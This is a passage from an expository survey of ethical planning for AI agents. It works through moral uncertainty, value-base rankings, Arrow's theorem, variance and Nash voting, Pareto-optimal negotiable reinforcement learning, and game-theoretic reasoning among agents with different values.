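The result changes when Kolker and colleagues return to valuing only the student's success and add a rule against misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks the rule, so no outcome of recommending it is acceptable. Ignoring the book is still acceptable in the 30% of cases where the student passes anyway, so the algorithm ignores it, and would do so even if the book guaranteed a pass.

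When theories have equal rank, the method adds up the probabilities of objectionable outcomes but ignores how serious each objection is. If waiting killed Hal 99% of the time and stealing was certain to save both neighbours, waiting would have a non-acceptability of 0.99 and stealing would still have 1. The method would therefore favour waiting, even though Hal would almost certainly die. The result would be the same even if the rule only forbade walking on Carla's lawn. Ranking utilitarianism above the rule gives the intuitive answer, but brings back strict priority between theories.

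The method can even favour a policy that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose one theory considers only Hal's welfare and an equally ranked one considers only Carla's:

| Plan | Effect on Hal | Effect on Carla | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | none | −5 for certain | 1 |
| Y | −1 for certain | none | 1 |
| Z | −100 with probability 0.1 | none | 0.1 |

Y and Z are equally good for Carla, but Hal's expected loss is 1 under Y and 10 under Z. Plan Z still has the lowest non-acceptability, because its outcome is objectionable only one time in ten, while Y always leaves Hal slightly worse off than X would.

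An option that the planner rejects can also change its choice. Suppose waiting carries a 0.4 risk that Hal dies, and stealing carries the original 0.25 risk of death for each neighbour. With separate theories for Hal and Carla, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.4 and stealing has 0.25, so Hal steals. Now add the option of taking all of Carla's supplies, which is certain to save him and kill her. This option has a non-acceptability of 1, but adding it means that Hal's theory also attacks the ordinary theft whenever he dies after it. That raises the ordinary theft's non-acceptability to 0.5, so Hal waits. A planner that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the two neighbours' expected welfare would never switch between existing options because of a new one that it rejects.

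### Searching for an acceptable policy

Non-acceptability depends on comparisons between complete policies, so a planner cannot calculate it backwards one step at a time. The algorithm of Kolker and colleagues first finds the policies that are undominated in expectation, treating each theory as a separate objective. It then uses arguments to compare those policies.

The first stage is a *heuristic search*, which uses rough estimates of future value to avoid exploring the whole problem. It starts from the initial state and keeps a set of possible scores for each state and time. Each score has one number or verdict per moral consideration. The search repeatedly updates these sets from later steps to earlier ones, deletes dominated scores, and continues only along actions that could still belong to an undominated policy.

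This stage would eliminate plan Z in the example, because Y is better for Hal in expectation and equally good for Carla. That result is welcome, but it means the algorithm does not always find the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, which the paper's definition requires.

The experiments extend Hal's case to 20 steps of ten minutes, with a 0.6 chance that he dies in each step without insulin. He will therefore almost certainly die if he waits for the delivery. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and forced to wait. He can also leave money, and a large amount has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin. Once Carla has lost her supply, she has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step.

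| Theories | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first, Hal's second | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first, Carla's second | Steal | 0 |
| Both at equal rank with a rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both with a rule against stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the larger amount | 0.147 |

Under Kolker and colleagues' own definitions, the 0.109 in the first row appears to come from Carla's death, although they suggest it probably comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Stealing gives Hal his best prospects, so a theory about his welfare cannot attack it. The probability that he survives two steps without insulin and is not caught is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128, and the probability that Carla then dies during the remaining 18 steps is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85.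 Multiplying these gives 0.109.

The rule against stealing adds 0.128, the chance that the theft takes place. That chance is low because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can steal in this longer version. This is why, when the rule has equal rank, he steals here but waits in the two-hour version. With compensation, the objection applies only when the money falls short, which adds 0.3 × 0.128 and brings the total to 0.147. The paper lists Carla's welfare below Hal's for that run, but the figure fits equal ranking.

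The algorithm can also handle ordinary goals and costs. Kolker and colleagues worry about *positive moral loops*, such as an investment system donating to charity until it is bankrupt. To prevent these, they set a budget for the expected cost, discard policies that exceed it, and choose the most acceptable policy that remains. Because policies can depend on time, the system can donate for a while and then return to its business.

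The budget takes priority over every moral theory. In the experiments, each step costs 1, the goal is for Hal to have insulin, and the budget is 18.5. Waiting for all 20 steps would exceed the budget, so the planner steals even when Carla's welfare is the only moral consideration. Adding the absolute rule against stealing leaves the non-acceptability at 0, probably because every policy within the budget carries some chance of theft, so they all violate the rule equally and none can attack another.

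Average run times were between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. The heuristics saved little work, because the search still explored 243 of the 286 combinations of state and time, or 271 when it included costs. At most eight undominated policies reached the second stage.

Larger problems could be much harder, because there can be many undominated policies, each with exponentially many histories to compare. Kolker and colleagues consider sampling histories at random or looking only a few steps ahead, but for now they recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They also note that the algorithm evaluates histories only from their endpoints, whereas Hansson would also look back from points along the way. In their 2023 paper, they asked whether an agent may ignore unhappiness that it causes and later makes up for. Evaluating histories only from their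 endpoints doesn't settle that question.

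## One planner acting for people with different values

In the cases so far, someone had already settled how the planner should rank its values. Now suppose Rob has a single toy, and Adam and Beth's parents disagree about the ranking. Both parents accept the values of subsistence, property and equality. The mother ranks them in that order, and the father ranks them in the reverse order. Rob is still a central planner, so everyone will follow the plan he chooses.

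| Plan | Children with a toy | Property | Equality | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the toy to Beth | 1 | yes | no | mother |
| Keep the toy | 0 | yes | yes | father |

Grandi and colleagues use these two plans to show how much the order of the levels matters. With subsistence first, the best Rob can do is give the toy to one of the children, but if subsistence and equality swap places, he should keep it. The parents agree about what each plan would lead to, so more information would not resolve their disagreement. Subsistence and equality both concern only the end of the plan, so taking turns with the toy, an obvious compromise, does not make a plan better under either parent's value base.

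### Merging value bases

Rob could try combining the parents' lists level by level. Level 1 would then contain the mother's two subsistence values and the father's equality value. Giving the toy to Beth and keeping it each satisfy one of these three. Both plans satisfy property at level 2, and level 3 contains the same three values as level 1. The plans therefore tie in the quantitative ordering and are incomparable in the qualitative one.

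The tie depends on how the parents write their values. If the mother adds "at least one child has a toy" to her first level, giving the toy away satisfies two values at that level and keeping it satisfies one, so Rob gives it away. Her own preference between the two plans hasn't changed, but the extra formula alone has given her more influence over the merged list.

With more people, the family could vote. Suppose Rob has time for one job before dinner. He can help with homework, take the children out for exercise or tidy their room, and each job satisfies exactly one value. The children's grandmother votes too:

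| Person | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | homework | exercise | tidiness |
| Father | exercise | tidiness | homework |
| Grandmother | tidiness | homework | exercise |

Homework beats exercise by two votes to one, exercise beats tidiness, and tidiness beats homework. Every plan loses to another, as in the earlier cycle over risk tolerance, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Voting on how to rank the values, instead of on the plans, produces the same cycle.

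Voting on each job separately can also produce a plan that violates a value everyone shares. Suppose Rob has time for all three jobs but only enough battery for two, and everyone agrees that he must not run flat. The mother wants homework and exercise, the father wants exercise and tidying, and the grandmother wants tidying and homework. Each job gets two votes out of three, so Rob sets out to do all of them and runs flat.

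### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem is about rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. The rule has to work for every combination of individual rankings, and the group's ranking must be complete and free of cycles. No such rule meets all three of these conditions:

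- *Pareto*: if everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

The theorem still applies when people are limited to value bases. In the family's case, reordering the three values produces all six possible rankings of the three jobs, so the limit rules out none of them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a version of the theorem about choices, in which adding an option must not make the planner switch from one old option to another.

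Each practical method gives up something that Arrow required:

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Follow one person, and consult the others only to break ties | non-dictatorship |
| Compare plans in pairs by majority vote | a ranking without cycles |
| Give points for each place in a person's ranking | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Discard only plans that are worse for someone and better for nobody | a complete ranking |
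| Add up numerical utilities | the use of rankings alone |

Ranking people by priority is less extreme when they are often indifferent. The mother does not mind which child gets the toy, so even if she comes first, the father can choose between Adam and Beth. He still has no say in whether Rob gives the toy away.

Under a points system, options with no chance of winning can change which option wins. Suppose the mother and grandmother prefer homework to exercise and the father prefers exercise. Homework wins if those are the only options. With tidying and doing nothing added, the mother and grandmother rank the options homework, exercise, tidying, nothing, while the father ranks them exercise, tidying, nothing, homework. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, exercise now wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their preference between homework and exercise.

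*Pareto filtering* discards a plan only if another plan is better for someone and worse for nobody. This is uncontroversial, but it often doesn't settle which plan to choose. For example, it keeps both one-toy plans and all three jobs.

Adding utilities always gives an answer, but people's numbers have to be on a common scale. The mother can keep the weights from the two-toy example, which are 4 for each child's subsistence, 2 for property and 1 for equality. For the father, let equality count for 6, property for 3 and each child's subsistence for 1. These weights reproduce each parent's ranking:

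| Plan | Mother | Father | Total | Total with the mother's weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the toy to Beth | 6 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Keep the toy | 3 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

Rob keeps the toy if the original weights are used and gives it away if the mother's weights are doubled. Doubling her weights would not change any choice she made for herself, even between risky plans, so nobody can tell from her choices which scale is right.

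The family could instead agree on a common scale and then look for a consensus. Suppose five relatives are asked how much weight equality should have, from 0 to 1, and answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The median, 0.3, minimises the total distance from their answers. The mean, 0.4, minimises the sum of the squared distances. The midpoint between the extremes, 0.55, minimises the largest distance, which protects the person furthest from the rest. If Rob keeps the toy whenever the weight is above 0.5, he keeps it only under the midpoint rule. Choosing how to average is therefore a moral choice between satisfying most people and protecting the one who disagrees most.

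### Uncertainty about which values are right

The parents disagree with each other, but a planner's designer can face a similar conflict alone. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that subsistence should come first and 40% likely that equality should. This is *moral uncertainty*, and she wants to act well despite it.

Ecoffet and Lehman study this problem in reinforcement learning. They give each moral theory a *credence*, or degree of belief, and the credences add up to 1. If the theories had a common scale, the planner could multiply each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence and add the results. But utilitarianism and deontology may not have one, and a theory whose scores were a million times larger would dominate the total.

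They therefore look for methods that give each theory *proportional say*, influence that depends on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own learning program, and all the programs have equal budgets for votes for or against actions. The planner multiplies each program's votes by its theory's credence, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory, given how the others vote.

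Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, flipping a switch harms one person, and doing nothing harms X people. Utilitarianism counts every harm, while their version of deontology counts only harms that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, however large X was, because each program had no later decision to save for and used its whole budget on the action it ranked highest. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, the programs saved some of their budgets for higher stakes.

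*Variance voting* prevents this kind of tactical spending. The planner calculates how good each action is according to each theory and rescales the numbers so that each theory has the same average spread. It then chooses the action a that maximises:

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Cᵢ is the credence in theory i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total value, under theory i, of taking action a in state s, and μᵢ(s) is its average over the available actions. σᵢ² is the variance of Qᵢ across actions, averaged over the states the agent may encounter.

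Because σᵢ is an average over states, the stakes in a particular state can still matter. Suppose the track is equally likely to have two people on it or ten. The planner flips the switch for two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 86%, while 42% is enough for ten. If there were always ten people, the rescaled difference between the two actions would be the same for both theories, and the planner would follow the theory with the higher credence, as in Nash voting.

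Variance voting can also reach compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman add the option of pushing a large man onto the track, and put two people instead of one on the side track. With ten people on the main track, and supposing the agent only ever faces this situation, the formula gives these scores:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Rescaled utilitarian | Rescaled deontological | Average at equal credence |
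|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Flipping the switch is not the top-ranked option under either theory, but the planner does it whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%. In the experiments, Nash voting almost never flipped the switch.

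Variance voting violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In another test, the agent can trigger a "doomsday" that has a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory would recommend it, but adding it greatly increases the utilitarian variance, which shrinks the rescaled difference between harming one person and letting ten come to harm. If the agent always faces the ten-person case, the credence in utilitarianism needed to flip the switch rises from 50% to about 77%. An agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism would therefore save the ten without the doomsday option but not with it. A designer could delete the option in advance, but Ecoffet and Lehman say it is not obvious how to do this in more complex cases. Nash voting did not have this problem in their test.

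They do not recommend one method over the other, and suggest that, given impossibility results like Arrow's, the only options are different trade-offs. Kolker and colleagues later replaced credences with a ranking of theories in their planner for Hal.

### Theories and people

The planner could use the same formulas to settle the parents' dispute. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a credence as a share of an imagined electorate, and they allow designers to set credences by surveying the people affected. For a single decision with fixed weights, the calculation is the same whether 0.6 is the probability that a theory is right or the share of people who accept it.

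Weights that represent a designer's credence in theories should change for different reasons than weights that represent people's shares of influence. A good argument for equality is a reason for an uncertain designer to raise her credence in it, but it does not entitle the father to a larger say than the mother. Surveys can blur this distinction because one result can bear on both kinds of weight. If 60% of people accept a theory, that may be weak evidence that it is true, but it is also a reason to give those people 60% of the influence.

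A planner that acts for several people has a reason to be fair to them over time. If Rob always follows the mother, the father can complain that he never gets his way. Tossing a coin or taking turns would address his complaint. A designer who is unsure which ethical theory is right has no such reason to alternate between theories. If she tossed a coin, she would sometimes do what she thinks is probably wrong without being fairer to anyone.

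People can also misrepresent what they want. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it is hard to get people to reveal their real preferences, whereas a program can in principle calculate a moral theory's preferences. Variance voting depends on honest scores, so it suits moral uncertainty better than it suits a family whose members report their own scores.

### When people also disagree about the facts

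The parents agreed on what would happen, but people can disagree about that too. Suppose Nora and Omar both need the only dose of a medicine, and a robot will decide tomorrow who gets it. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and Omar thinks 10%. The weather doesn't affect how much either of them needs the dose.

Tossing a coin would give each a 0.5 chance of getting the dose. Under the policy "give it to Nora if it rains and to Omar if it doesn't", each believes their own chance is 0.9, so both prefer the policy. The two chances add up to 1.8, although there is only one dose.

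When people have the same beliefs and each person's expected utility is treated as a separate objective, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of those utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) explain this result, which comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in *Servant of Many Masters*.

The reason is geometric. For two people, each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities. If the planner can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex polygon, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper right boundary. Through any point on that boundary, one can draw a straight line with the whole polygon on one side, and its slope gives the two weights.

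Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, so it would not settle the dispute between Adam and Beth's parents. It also assumes that everyone maximises expected utility, so the parents would first have to replace their strict levels with finite weights.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the decision theorist Philippe Mongin showed that this approach fails when people's beliefs differ. In his setting, each person has their own probabilities and utilities, and the group must have a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. He proves that, under some technical restrictions, weak versions of the Pareto condition allow only dictatorial rules, and a stronger version allows no rule. He notes an exception to the stronger result when people have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

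The dose gives a small version of the argument. Consider two policies that never give Omar the dose:

- If it rains, Nora gets the dose with probability 0.1. If it is dry, nobody gets it.
- If it is dry, Nora gets the dose with probability 0.9. If it rains, nobody gets it.

Nora gives herself a 0.09 chance under either policy, so she is indifferent, and so is Omar. If the group must be indifferent whenever everyone is, and it cares at all about Nora, it must put the chance of rain at 0.9. By the same argument, if it cares at all about Omar, it must put the chance at 0.1. It can't hold both beliefs, so it has to ignore one of them. The stronger Pareto condition forbids ignoring either person, because it requires the group to prefer any policy that is better for one and no worse for the other.

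### Spurious unanimity

One response is to question the Pareto condition. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that it applies equally whether people prefer an option for the same reasons or for conflicting ones. He calls agreement for conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity* and argues that it should not bind the group. For example, Nora and Omar both like the rain policy, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the weather.

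The tribute *Philippe Mongin* illustrates the problem with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Qu describes a similar example from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, in which two people agree to a duel because each expects to gain and the other to lose. Under the ordinary Pareto condition, an arbiter who knew only that both preferred to fight would have to approve the duel.

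Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid the impossibility by applying the condition only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its belief is a weighted sum of individual beliefs. If the beliefs get equal weight, the group puts the chance of rain at 0.5. If Nora's and Omar's utilities also get equal weight, the group has no reason to prefer the rain policy to a coin toss.

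### Giving more weight to the better predictor

Critch and his co-authors take the opposite approach and keep the Pareto condition, with each person judging policies by their own beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a planner must then change people's weights as it makes observations. At each step, a Pareto-optimal policy for two people chooses the action that maximises:

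w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(o | a) is the probability person 1 originally gave to everything the planner has observed so far, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the utility person 1 would now expect from the proposed action. The terms for person 2 are defined the same way.

If Nora and Omar start with weights of 0.5 and it rains, hers becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her weight is now nine times his, so she gets the dose. If it is dry, the weights are reversed.

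This example alone does not prove that fixed weights are inadequate, because with equal fixed weights the robot would be indifferent between Nora and Omar and could use the weather to break the tie. In Critch and Russell's example, fixed weights fall short even with tie-breaking. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal fixed weights, the robot would always split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Critch and Russell check every other pair of fixed weights, including those that create ties, and each leaves at least one person expecting less than 27.

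Small disagreements don't lead to a bet, because the robot gives one person the whole cake only if that person has more than two thirds of the total weight. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their predictions, the one who turned out to be right would have 60% of the weight, and the robot would split the cake.

The proof uses an imaginary, hidden coin toss to determine which person is right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. Person 1 is right with probability w₁, and person 2 with probability w₂. A policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is best for a planner in this situation. As the planner makes observations, it updates its belief about the coin by the ordinary rules of probability, which changes the weights.

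Critch admits that mixing facts with values in this way is often considered a mistake. It also limits how far the same mathematics can be applied to moral uncertainty. If a utilitarian expects rain and a deontologist expects sun, a wet day is no evidence for utilitarianism. A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right should update her credences only on evidence or arguments that bear on the theories themselves. Nora's and Omar's weights can change with the weather because they represent the terms of a bet, not the plausibility of each person's values.

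*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested such a planner on a simulated frozen lake. One person wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. Another wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. In a world where moves always succeed, the robot first heads for goal 2. After eight successful moves in a row, it turns towards goal 1. By then, those successes have multiplied the first person's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6.

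If moves can fail and the first one does, the weight of the person who wanted goal 1 drops permanently to 0, because they had given that failure a probability of 0. This is a harsh penalty for overconfidence, and it applies however important goal 1 is to that person.

Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulated runs at each point to estimate how much reward the losing person would expect. The person who wanted goal 2 stayed hopeful until the robot turned away, when their expectations fell sharply. The person who wanted goal 1 lost hope as soon as the first move slipped. Desai and colleagues recognise that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

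### Is the bet fair?

In the reviews that NIPS published with the paper (2018), one reviewer doubts that people would insist on Pareto optimality here, arguing that they often seem to prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. In the cake example, splitting the cake produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 for one person and nothing for the other. Alice and Bob both accept the bet beforehand only because their expected utilities add up to 54, although the bet can produce only 30 in total.

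A defender of such bets can reply that Alice and Bob are adults who know the terms, and that a robot that refuses the bets overrides their judgement. That reply has some force when the bet is over a cake, but much less when it is over a medicine. Predicting the weather correctly does not change how much a person needs the medicine. If Nora needed the dose more than Omar, a robot that used the bet might still give it to him on a dry day.

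Pareto optimality also permits extreme unfairness, even when people agree about the facts. Critch observes that serving one person and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, but that nobody would expect two nations to agree to such a policy. The starting weights would have to come from a theory of bargaining that accounts for what each side could get without an agreement and for private information. If Omar knows that Nora has seen a forecast he has not, he should want to learn from it before betting against her. The theorem assumes that each person already knows what the other believes and still disagrees.

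The reviewer also doubts whether people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Critch, too, warns that people might have an incentive to report false beliefs, as a variation on the cake example shows. Suppose Alice thinks red is 70% likely and Bob thinks it is 45% likely. If both are honest and start with equal weights, neither can reach a two-thirds share, so the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. If Alice claims to be 95% sure of red, a red cake raises her share to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.45), or about 68%, and she gets the whole cake. A green cake goes entirely to Bob. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, while Bob expects only 0.55 × 30 = 16.5, so her exaggeration has forced him into a bet he would have refused.

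A planner can avoid these bets by using a single set of beliefs, based on the best available evidence, and fixed weights on people's utilities. With equal weights, it would split the cake whatever its colour. It would have to refuse some policies that everyone prefers in advance, but only when those preferences depend on conflicting predictions. In medical decisions, that seems a smaller fault than making people's treatment depend on whether they predicted the rain correctly.

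## Agents that plan separately with different values

Suppose the two parents each buy a robot instead of arguing over one. Each robot uses its owner's ranking, with subsistence first for the mother and equality first for the father. There is no central planner, so each robot chooses only its own actions. This can easily happen in open systems, which agents built by different people can join. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* points out that we cannot assume all agents in such a system follow the same ethical code, and that its designer cannot simply impose norms.

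### What the shared value base was doing

When an agent compares its individual plans, it considers everything the others might do and uses the value base only to rank the resulting histories. Each agent can therefore use its own value base, and Grandi and colleagues' definitions of optimism, pessimism and anticipated blame still apply. A pessimistic agent already allows for every action the others could take, so its choice of plan doesn't depend on whether they share its values.

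Conclusions about groups are less secure. Grandi and colleagues claim that nobody violates property if all the agents are optimists, but this can fail if one agent doesn't value property. In the example with two toys and two steps, the claim still holds if the agents merely rank the three values differently. Some joint plan satisfies all three values, so it comes first in every order, and any plan that includes taking a toy has a worse best case. Now suppose Beth's value base leaves property out. If she takes toy 2 from Rob in the first step, her best case is that Rob gives toy 1 to Adam, which satisfies every value she has. The plan is non-dominated for her, so she may violate property even though everyone is an optimist and Rob and Adam still value it.

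The coordination theorem in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* also depends on the agents sharing values. Suppose a window is shut, Nora wants it open, Omar wants it shut, and each has one step to act. If Nora tries to open the window while Omar pushes it closed, their actions conflict and it stays shut. Nora avoids anticipated passive responsibility for missing her goal by trying to open the window, because if it stays shut, nothing else she could have done would have opened it. Omar avoids this responsibility for his own goal by pushing the window closed. When both act this way, Nora misses a goal that was achievable.

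This is consistent with the theorem, which requires every agent to avoid responsibility for the *same* failure. Omar could have let the window open by doing nothing, so he did not avoid responsibility for the failure of Nora's goal. The theorem still applies to any goal that the agents share. Drivers with different destinations can prevent a collision if each avoids responsibility for one, but a driver who cares more about arriving on time may be unwilling to do so.

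Grandi and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Dimarogonas (2015) in which cooperating robots have independent temporal-logic goals and partial information, and can communicate. Each goal has strict and flexible parts, but the model provides no way to rank the flexible parts by importance.

### What an agent gains by knowing the others' values

An agent that knows another's values, and expects it to act on them, can rule out some of the plans the other might follow. The other agent may be doing the same, which turns planning into a *game* in the sense of game theory. The standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

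Suppose there is one toy and one step. The mother's robot has the toy and can give it to Beth or keep it. The father's robot can try to take the toy for itself or do nothing. If the mother's robot gives Beth the toy while the father's robot tries to take it, the actions conflict and the toy stays where it is.

| Mother's robot | Father's robot | Beth has a toy | Property | Equality | Rank for mother's robot | Rank for father's robot |
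|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives | does nothing | yes | yes | no | 1 | 4 |
| keeps | does nothing | no | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| gives | takes | no | no | yes | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) |
| keeps | takes | no | no | yes | 3 (tie) | 2 (tie) |

The mother's robot never does better by keeping the toy than by giving it away, and keeping it is worse if the father's robot does nothing. If the father's robot knows this, it expects the gift and tries to take the toy, which preserves equality but not property. These choices form the only equilibrium in which neither robot chooses at random.

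Both robots would prefer the history in which the mother's robot keeps the toy and the father's robot does nothing. They cannot settle on it, because if the father's robot does nothing, the mother's robot does better by giving the toy to Beth. A promise by the mother's robot to keep the toy would help only if it ranked keeping promises above subsistence.

Under pessimism, the mother's robot has no reason to prefer either action, since the worst case of both is that the other robot takes the toy. The father's robot takes the toy, because doing nothing might leave equality violated. If the mother's robot also used the father's ranking, it would never gain by giving the toy away, and the father's robot could safely do nothing if it knew this. A pessimistic robot would still try to take the toy, violating property to prevent a gift that the other robot would not make.

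### When there is no equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed plans. Suppose there are two corridors, and robot A wants to be in the same one as robot B, but B wants to be in a different one from A. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random and maximise expected utility. In this game's equilibrium, each robot chooses each corridor half the time.

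Strict priorities can remove even that equilibrium. A might also have a second, less important value, which is to use the left corridor. If B goes left half the time, A is equally likely to meet it on either side, so A follows the lower value and always goes left. B should then always go right, but then A should go right too. If B favours one side even slightly, A always goes there, and B should again switch. So no equilibrium exists if A compares expected scores level by level. Finite weights restore an equilibrium. For example, if meeting B counts for 10 and using the left corridor for 1, B can go right 55% of the time, which makes A's two options equally good, while A goes left half the time.

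Equilibria can also be hard to find. To check a proposed equilibrium, a computer must look for a better plan for each agent while the others' plans stay fixed. With a single agent, this means testing whether a plan is non-dominated, which is PSPACE-complete. If plans are short enough to write out, deciding whether any equilibrium exists is in Σ₂ᴾ.

The problem is harder when agents use policies. Suppose one agent's goal is φ and the other's is ¬φ. An equilibrium in which the first agent succeeds exists exactly when that agent has a winning policy, since otherwise the second agent could change its policy and stop the first. Deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is therefore at least as hard as reactive synthesis, which is 2EXPTIME-complete.

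### Reasoning from one's own values

A planner that treats other agents as players in a game has to know what they value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2018), in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, propose a method that uses only the planner's own beliefs and preferences. It builds on the philosopher Chaïm Perelman's idea that an argument convinces a particular *audience*, which they represent as a set of values ranked by preference. They also quote John Searle, who held that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree because their values differ.

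In this approach, an agent argues for an action by claiming that, in the present circumstances, it will achieve a goal and so promote some value. An opponent can dispute the facts or point to a value that the action would harm. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based Argumentation* that an attack fails if the audience prefers the value behind the attacked argument to the value behind the attack. The same debate can therefore end differently for the mother's robot and the father's.

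Earlier versions of the method selected a desirable joint action and used it as an argument for the agent to do its part. But the other agents might not do theirs, and answering this objection required assumptions about each agent's beliefs and values, and about what each agent assumed about the others. The 2018 version instead considers every joint action that contains a given individual action. It distinguishes values the action is certain to promote from those it might promote or harm, depending on what the others do.

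One of its examples is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add two values to money, avoiding guilt and keeping one's self-esteem:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Promoted | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | both players' money | nothing |
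| cooperates | defects | player 2's money | player 1's money and self-esteem, player 2's freedom from guilt |
| defects | cooperates | player 1's money | player 2's money and self-esteem, player 1's freedom from guilt |
| defects | defects | nothing | nothing |

Payoffs are measured relative to mutual defection, because a player can always guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. The agent weighs each value in terms of its own money and calculates the expected utility of each action. Let p be the probability that player 2 cooperates. If player 1 cares only about its own money, cooperating is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 4p, so defecting is always better. If the guilt of defecting against a cooperator is as bad as losing 3, defecting is worth only 4p − 3p = p, and player 1 should cooperate when p is above 1/2. If cooperating with a defector also causes a loss of self-esteem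 as bad as losing 1, player 1 should cooperate only when p is above 2/3.

These thresholds depend on weights. If avoiding guilt were on a level above money, player 1 would cooperate however small the chance that player 2 would too.

The other example is the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a respondent part of a sum of money. If the respondent accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. Purely selfish players would make tiny offers and accept them. However, Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite a review of 37 papers that found proposers offered 40% on average and respondents rejected 16% of offers. Behaviour also differs between societies. Among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in large crews, the average offer was 58% and nobody rejected one. Hadza respondents rejected 24% of offers, and the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected some offers for being too generous.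 A proposer who assumed that everyone was selfish, or that everyone shared the proposer's own values, would often be wrong.

For the proposer's own values, the model gives these effects:

| Offer | If the respondent accepts | If the respondent rejects |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | gains money, is generous, shares are unequal | is generous, loses money and contentment |
| 50% | gains money, is generous | is generous, loses money and contentment |
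| 35–50% | gains money, shares are unequal | loses money |
| Less than 35% | gains money and contentment, shares are unequal | loses money and contentment |

A pessimist who cares only about money has no reason to prefer one offer over another, since the respondent could reject all of them. A pessimist who cares about money and contentment would offer between 35% and 50%. A proposer who puts generosity first should offer half or more, and doesn't need to predict the respondent's reply to decide this.

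The method also groups joint actions by their result, so it doesn't have to list what each agent might do when there are many agents. Suppose five respondents decide independently and each has a one in six chance of rejecting a fair offer. The proposer needs to know only the rule for combining their answers. The offer succeeds about 96% of the time if a majority is enough, but only 40% if the respondents must be unanimous.

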